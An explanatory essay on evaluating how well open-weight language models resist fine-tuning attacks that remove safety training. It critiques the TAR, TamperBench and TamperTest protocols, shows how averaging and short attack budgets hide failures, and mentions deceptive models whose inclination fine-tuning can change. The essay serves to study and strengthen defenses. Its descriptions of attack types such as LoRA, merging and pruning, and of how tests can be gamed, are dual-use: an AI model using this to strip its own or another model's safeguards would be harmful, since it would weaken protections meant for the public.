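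According to 刘, DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that can deceive but isn't inclined to from one that is both able and inclined. This distinction makes sense for a hosted service, where the company controls the weights. In an open-weight model, however, fine-tuning can change the inclination and leave the ability in place. If approval depended on how the unmodified weights behaved, even a well-meant rule could reward the wrong property, because a developer could get approval with safety training that lasted only until someone modified the model.

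## What would an honest durability metric require?

An honest durability score would report the worst harm skilled testers could get from a model within a stated budget, alongside the same figure for an undefended model. No published protocol does all of this yet, and no test could prove that a model will withstand every attack. Tests could still support narrower claims, which would help a developer decide whether to release a model.

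### A rating that names the attacker

Qi and colleagues compare measuring durability to rating safes against burglary. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can tell from this definition that the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

A durability claim likewise has to state its threat model: who the attacker is, which ways of changing the model are allowed, and what resources the attacker has. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes the claim. The TAR paper reported that LoRA attacks largely broke its safeguard, but, as Qi and colleagues point out, it didn't emphasize this in its security claims. Those claims should have either excluded LoRA attacks or acknowledged that the safeguard failed against them.

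In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues sensibly assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing power that went into pretraining the model, because someone with that much could train a model without safeguards. But their listed attacks on hazardous knowledge stop at 500 steps, a tiny fraction of pretraining. An attacker could use far more computing power than those attacks did and still stay within the assumed limit, and the results don't cover that range.

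An honest metric should also measure the attack budget in more than one unit. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and effort as possible measures, and a defense that adds many steps to an attack may add very little to its cost. They also list kinds of tampering that researchers have not yet studied adversarially against tamper-resistant training, such as pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely). A developer can honestly limit a claim to fine-tuning, but the claim then doesn't cover these other methods.

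Fifteen minutes of resistance is worth much less in a model than in a safe. A safe only has to delay a burglar until someone responds to the alarm, but nobody interrupts a person who has downloaded a model. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, while one successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone.

### Attackers who know the defense

Testers who use only standard attacks learn how a defense performs against attackers who don't adapt to it. Qi and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which testers design for each defense. They developed their own more consistent attack on TAR by studying why the usual attack sometimes failed. A blind search might eventually have found the same attack, but they knew where to look because they understood the defense.

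Testers also need attacks that the developer never saw, and should score them separately from attacks the developer has already trained the model to resist.

The current TAR paper gives enough detail to separate the two kinds for one patch, which added to TAR's training an attack that switches its own training data partway through. With the patch, average accuracy after the 26 biosecurity attacks in the test fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. For the two attacks of the kind the patch targeted, it fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and for the other 24, from 43.8% to 35.7%. The patch thus helped against attacks it didn't target, though several of the 24 closely resemble other attacks used in TAR's training.

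Good unseen attacks can be hard to get. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity safeguard with a dataset they had kept out of training. They couldn't obtain an equally good dataset for chemical security or cybersecurity, so they left that type of attack out of the tests in those two areas.

### Repeated runs

A single failed attack can be luck. In the earlier invented example, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The same reasoning shows how little a few failures prove. If $n$ independent runs all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

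$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails in all three attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 63%. After five straight failures, the limit is 45%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tamirisa and colleagues now use three runs per attack, and Qi and colleagues used five. That few runs is often enough to expose an unreliable defense, but it can't establish that a defense is reliable. The number of runs should depend on how many tries the attacker gets under the threat model.

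### The worst case and the mean

Averaging over different attacks can hide a failure completely. In another invented example, 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy on hazardous questions at 27%, close to chance, and two raise it to 60%. The mean is

$$\frac{26 \times 27 + 2 \times 60}{28} \approx 29.4\%$$

The worst case is 60%. The mean is the expected result for someone who picks an attack from the list at random, but a real attacker would use one of the two that work. Adding 28 more variations of the failed attacks would lower the mean to 28.2%.

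The first TAR evaluation was built much like this. Qi and colleagues found that 20 of its 28 biosecurity attacks used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and both got past the safeguard. The TAR paper's main table gave the unweighted mean across attacks, so the most effective kind of attack made up only 7% of the average.

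The current version has 26 attacks, and 20 of them still share one dataset. The final figure of 35.2% is an average across all the attacks, each averaged over three runs, so it doesn't show how well the best run or the best attack did. Four attacks reached 60% or more, which means the other 22 averaged less than 31%. A separate chart does show the result for each attack.

Qi and colleagues say that an average should account for clusters of similar attacks. In the invented example, if the two successful attacks were the only ones using LoRA, giving LoRA and full fine-tuning equal weight would raise the average from 29.4% to 43.5%. But this average depends on how the evaluator groups the attacks. The worst case doesn't depend on the grouping, but it tends to rise with the number of attempts, so two models' worst cases are comparable only if testers tried equally hard to break both.

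### Growing budgets and an undefended model

A result at one attack budget doesn't show what happens at a larger one. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during each attack, which showed that most defenses only delayed the damage. They cite a check that Carlini and colleagues recommend for other attacks on AI models, which is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate doesn't rise. If it does, the test stopped too early. The reasoning is that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

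A fine-tuning attack may keep weakening a defense for as long as the attack continues. In that case, no single number describes the defense's durability, and the tester should publish the whole curve of attack success against attack length.

The curve also needs an undefended model under the same attack. Without one, a low harm score could mean either a strong defense or a weak attack. The comparison also gives a useful measure of delay. Let $B(h)$ be the budget an attacker needs to reach harm level $h$:

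$$\text{delay factor} = \frac{B_{\text{defended}}(h)}{B_{\text{undefended}}(h)}$$

If the undefended model reaches that level after \$5 of computing and the defended one after \$10, the factor is 2. But an extra \$5 won't deter anyone, so a developer should publish the amounts as well as the ratio.

Before comparing the two models, testers should try to speed up the attack on each. The October 2026 re-test of filtered models showed that rewriting a model's weights without changing its answers can make an attack faster or slower. If a tester attacks only the released version of the weights, the delay may come from that version alone.

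### Ability and harmless topics

A broken model can look safe, so testers need to measure ability before the attack, to see how much the defense reduced it, and during the attack, to see whether the attacker still has a working model. Some of the tests should require written answers, because the second TAR model kept most of its multiple-choice score but lost nearly all its ability to solve grade-school math problems.

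General tests can also miss damage to knowledge closely related to the suppressed subject. That TAR model often gave garbled answers to basic biology questions, which is why Qi and colleagues recommend checking for overly aggressive unlearning. They also suggest asking the hazardous questions in several reasonable formats, although nobody can test every format.

### TamperBench: a search for the most harmful working model

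The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing the worst case. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, it works as follows:

1. A search program tries 40 versions of the attack, using earlier results to choose later settings.
2. After each try, the researchers measure the altered model's harmfulness with StrongREJECT and its ability with MMLU-Pro.
3. They discard every version that lost more than 10% of the model's ability score from before the attack.
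4. They keep the most harmful version that remains.

If $H_i$ and $U_i$ are harmfulness and ability after try $i$, and $U_0$ is ability before the attack, the result is

$$\max_{i \le 40} H_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_i \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

The results include both the highest score over all attacks and the average over malicious ones. The average gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would need to do. Every model is tested the same number of times against each fine-tuning attack, so the worst cases are fairly comparable.

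However, the search optimizes only for harmfulness and applies the ability limit at the end, so it may spend many of its 40 tries on settings that ruin the model. An attacker who optimized for harm and ability together might do better. This matters most for a defense that makes attacks damage the model's abilities, because more of the tries would be unusable. The attack on internal activations was run without a search because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. The lack of a search may partly explain its milder results.

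The 10% limit is also somewhat arbitrary. Relaxing it to 20% raised harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. The researchers measured ability on 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. A 10% loss from that score is only 4.5 points, so chance may decide some borderline cases.

A bigger problem arises when the defense has damaged the model. An attacked copy of the undefended Llama-3 model had to score at least about 0.405 on MMLU-Pro, but a copy of the TAR model, which started much lower, needed only about 0.162. A TAR copy could meet that minimum and still be nearly useless, which would lower its harmfulness score. Hossain and colleagues report TAR's low starting ability, and its harmfulness score should be read alongside that figure.

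MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities, but the evidence mostly concerns models whose MMLU-Pro scores fell. When tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores on four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports discarding models that exceed the limit on MMLU-Pro loss, but it doesn't show that models within the limit kept their other abilities. The TAR model's loss of math ability is a reason to check.

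Even the worst case in TamperBench depends on the attacker's resources. In a side experiment on a Llama-3.1 model, increasing the number of harmful examples available to the attack raised the best StrongREJECT scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

### TamperTest: an average over the whole attack

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) propose a single score for the whole course of an attack. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps with each of four attacks and tested them every 100 steps.

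Safety, $S(t)$, is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps. Ability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under their product:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The paper's formula doesn't divide by the attack's length, $T$, but the reported scores, from 0.145 to 0.358, make sense only as averages.

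Multiplying safety and ability at each moment avoids giving credit to a model that is never safe and useful at the same time. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully useful but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average ability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, while its TRI is zero.

The area can still mislead, because it combines how well a model resists with how long it does so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A holds a product of 0.6 for 500 steps and then drops to zero, while model B holds 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. The table gives the area before dividing by the attack's length, which doesn't affect the ranking.

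| Length of test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 300 | 150 |
| 1,000 steps | 300 | 300 |
| 2,000 steps, if B's resistance persists | 300 | 600 |

A developer could make either model score higher than the other by choosing when to stop the test. At 1,000 steps their average scores are equal, although one model has failed completely and the other hasn't changed. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and ability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so an attacker could save copies of the model along the way and keep the best one rather than accept the average.

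The two highest-ranked models, Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), had no special defense. The score measures how much hazardous biology a model knows, whether or not anyone tried to suppress that knowledge. A model that is weak in biology and good at other subjects can therefore score well even if it has no resistance to attack.

The best defended model was a Llama-3 trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training. It scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama-3.1 scored 0.316. This difference is too small to show that the defense helped, although Dahlgren and Muhamed say that the defended model outperformed the baseline. Changing how many examples the attack processed at each step moved the Llama-3.1 score by 0.022, and the two models come from different Llama versions.

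TAR came last with 0.145, though the paper's text gives 0.161. Its average safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer, and those failures counted as safe. Capping the safety score at 0.75, which is what random guessing would earn, would remove the reward for doing worse than chance.

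The two protocols also score an attack differently when it makes the model collapse. TamperBench discards an attack that ruins the model, which helps the defender, while TamperTest lowers the defender's score. TamperBench's approach makes more sense for a defense such as CTRAP, which is meant to make harmful training destroy the model. Honest users need the released model and harmlessly fine-tuned copies to work, but the defender has no reason to keep an attacker's copy useful.

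### How could a developer game these requirements?

A developer could follow every rule above and still produce a flattering score.

| Requirement | How a developer could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | Allow only attacks that the defense can stop | Outsiders set a minimum list |
| Attackers who know the defense | Give a weak team very little time | Publish the team's hours and computing budget |
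| Unseen attacks | Use slight variations of familiar ones | Require a different method or source of data |
| Repeated runs | Stop after a lucky series of failures | Fix the number of runs in advance |
| Growing budgets | End the curve just before the defense fails | Set the endpoint by what an attacker can afford |
| Undefended model | Choose an unusually fragile one | Use the same model from before the defense |
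| Ability | Choose tests that the damaged model can still pass | Include tests with written answers |
| Harmless topics | Train the model on the test questions | Write new questions for each test |
| Outside testers | Publish only the favorable reports | Let the testers publish every result |

Outside testing does the most to support the other requirements, because a tester who gains nothing from a high score has less reason to use these tricks. Casper and colleagues found that the resistance outsiders have confirmed is far below what developers of defenses often report. But a tester who depends on the developer for money or future work shares some of its incentives.

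Keeping the attacks private would add another safeguard, since a developer can't train against an attack that nobody has described. It would also avoid publishing instructions for removing a model's safety training. But readers couldn't judge whether the attacks were any good. A tester could partly fix this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the attack code before the test and showing the code to a few independent reviewers.

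A developer can optimize for a private test without seeing its contents, for example by submitting 20 versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. To limit this, testers would have to cap the number of submissions and disclose how many there were.

Regularly replacing some of the attacks would limit the damage from leaks and repeated submissions. It would also make scores from different years hard to compare, unless testers kept a few attacks fixed or ran the new ones on older models. Open-weight models are easier to retest, because anyone with a copy can test it again years later.

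A developer could also register a claim before testing begins, with the permitted attacks, the budget, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. This would prevent the developer from changing the claim after seeing the results. The TAR paper's claim went from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds", and a public register would have kept both versions. A registered plan may contain weak attacks, so testers should be free to add stronger ones if they label them as additions.

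TamperBench's eight fine-tuning attacks, with 40 versions of each, require 320 runs per model. At a hypothetical \$30 a run, testing one model would cost \$9,600, and adding an undefended model for comparison would bring the total to \$19,200. Running every version five times on both models would cost \$96,000. A tester could instead run only the most successful version of each attack four more times, which would add just \$1,920 for the two models but might miss a version that works only occasionally. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing is computationally prohibitive and that nobody yet knows which versions of an attack are redundant.

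### What can a finite test certify?

One could object that all of this effort is misplaced, because attackers have endless options and testers can try only a few. Let $H(B)$ be the worst harm that any attack could cause with budget $B$, and let $H_{\text{test}}(B)$ be the worst that the testers found. Then

$$H_{\text{test}}(B) \le H(B)$$

A test can prove that a defense fails, but it can never prove that the defense is safe against every attack. More testing may uncover more successful attacks, but nobody can tell how many remain undiscovered. Qi and colleagues note that after a decade of research on image classifiers, defenses published at leading conferences still broke under slight changes to the attack.

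The objection is right that no test can certify that a safeguard resists every attack, whatever the attacker's resources. Such a claim would also almost certainly be false, since enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard. It is more useful to measure the resources an attacker needs, which a finite test can partly do.

A developer could make a bounded claim such as this invented one: "Outside testers who knew how the defense works tried eight kinds of fine-tuning, with 40 versions of each and up to \$1,000 of computing per run. No attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.3 while keeping 90% of the undefended model's ability. The undefended model exceeded 0.3 after \$5 of computing."

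Anyone could refute that claim with one successful attack that stayed within its terms. An attack that cost \$5,000 wouldn't refute it, but would show that the protection fails at that budget. The claim also avoids TamperBench's problem with damaged models, because it uses the undefended version as the baseline for ability. But a defense that had already ruined the model would pass easily, so the developer would also have to publish the released model's ability scores.

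If testers draw 59 attacks at random from a clearly defined set and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the attacks in that set would succeed. However, real attackers don't choose at random and may use attacks outside the set.

Whether a bounded claim is enough depends on what the model could do without its safeguard. An extra \$1,000 might discourage someone who wants a chatbot that insults people, but it would hardly matter to a group seriously trying to build a weapon. The claim also needs a date, because attacks will keep improving after release and the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.
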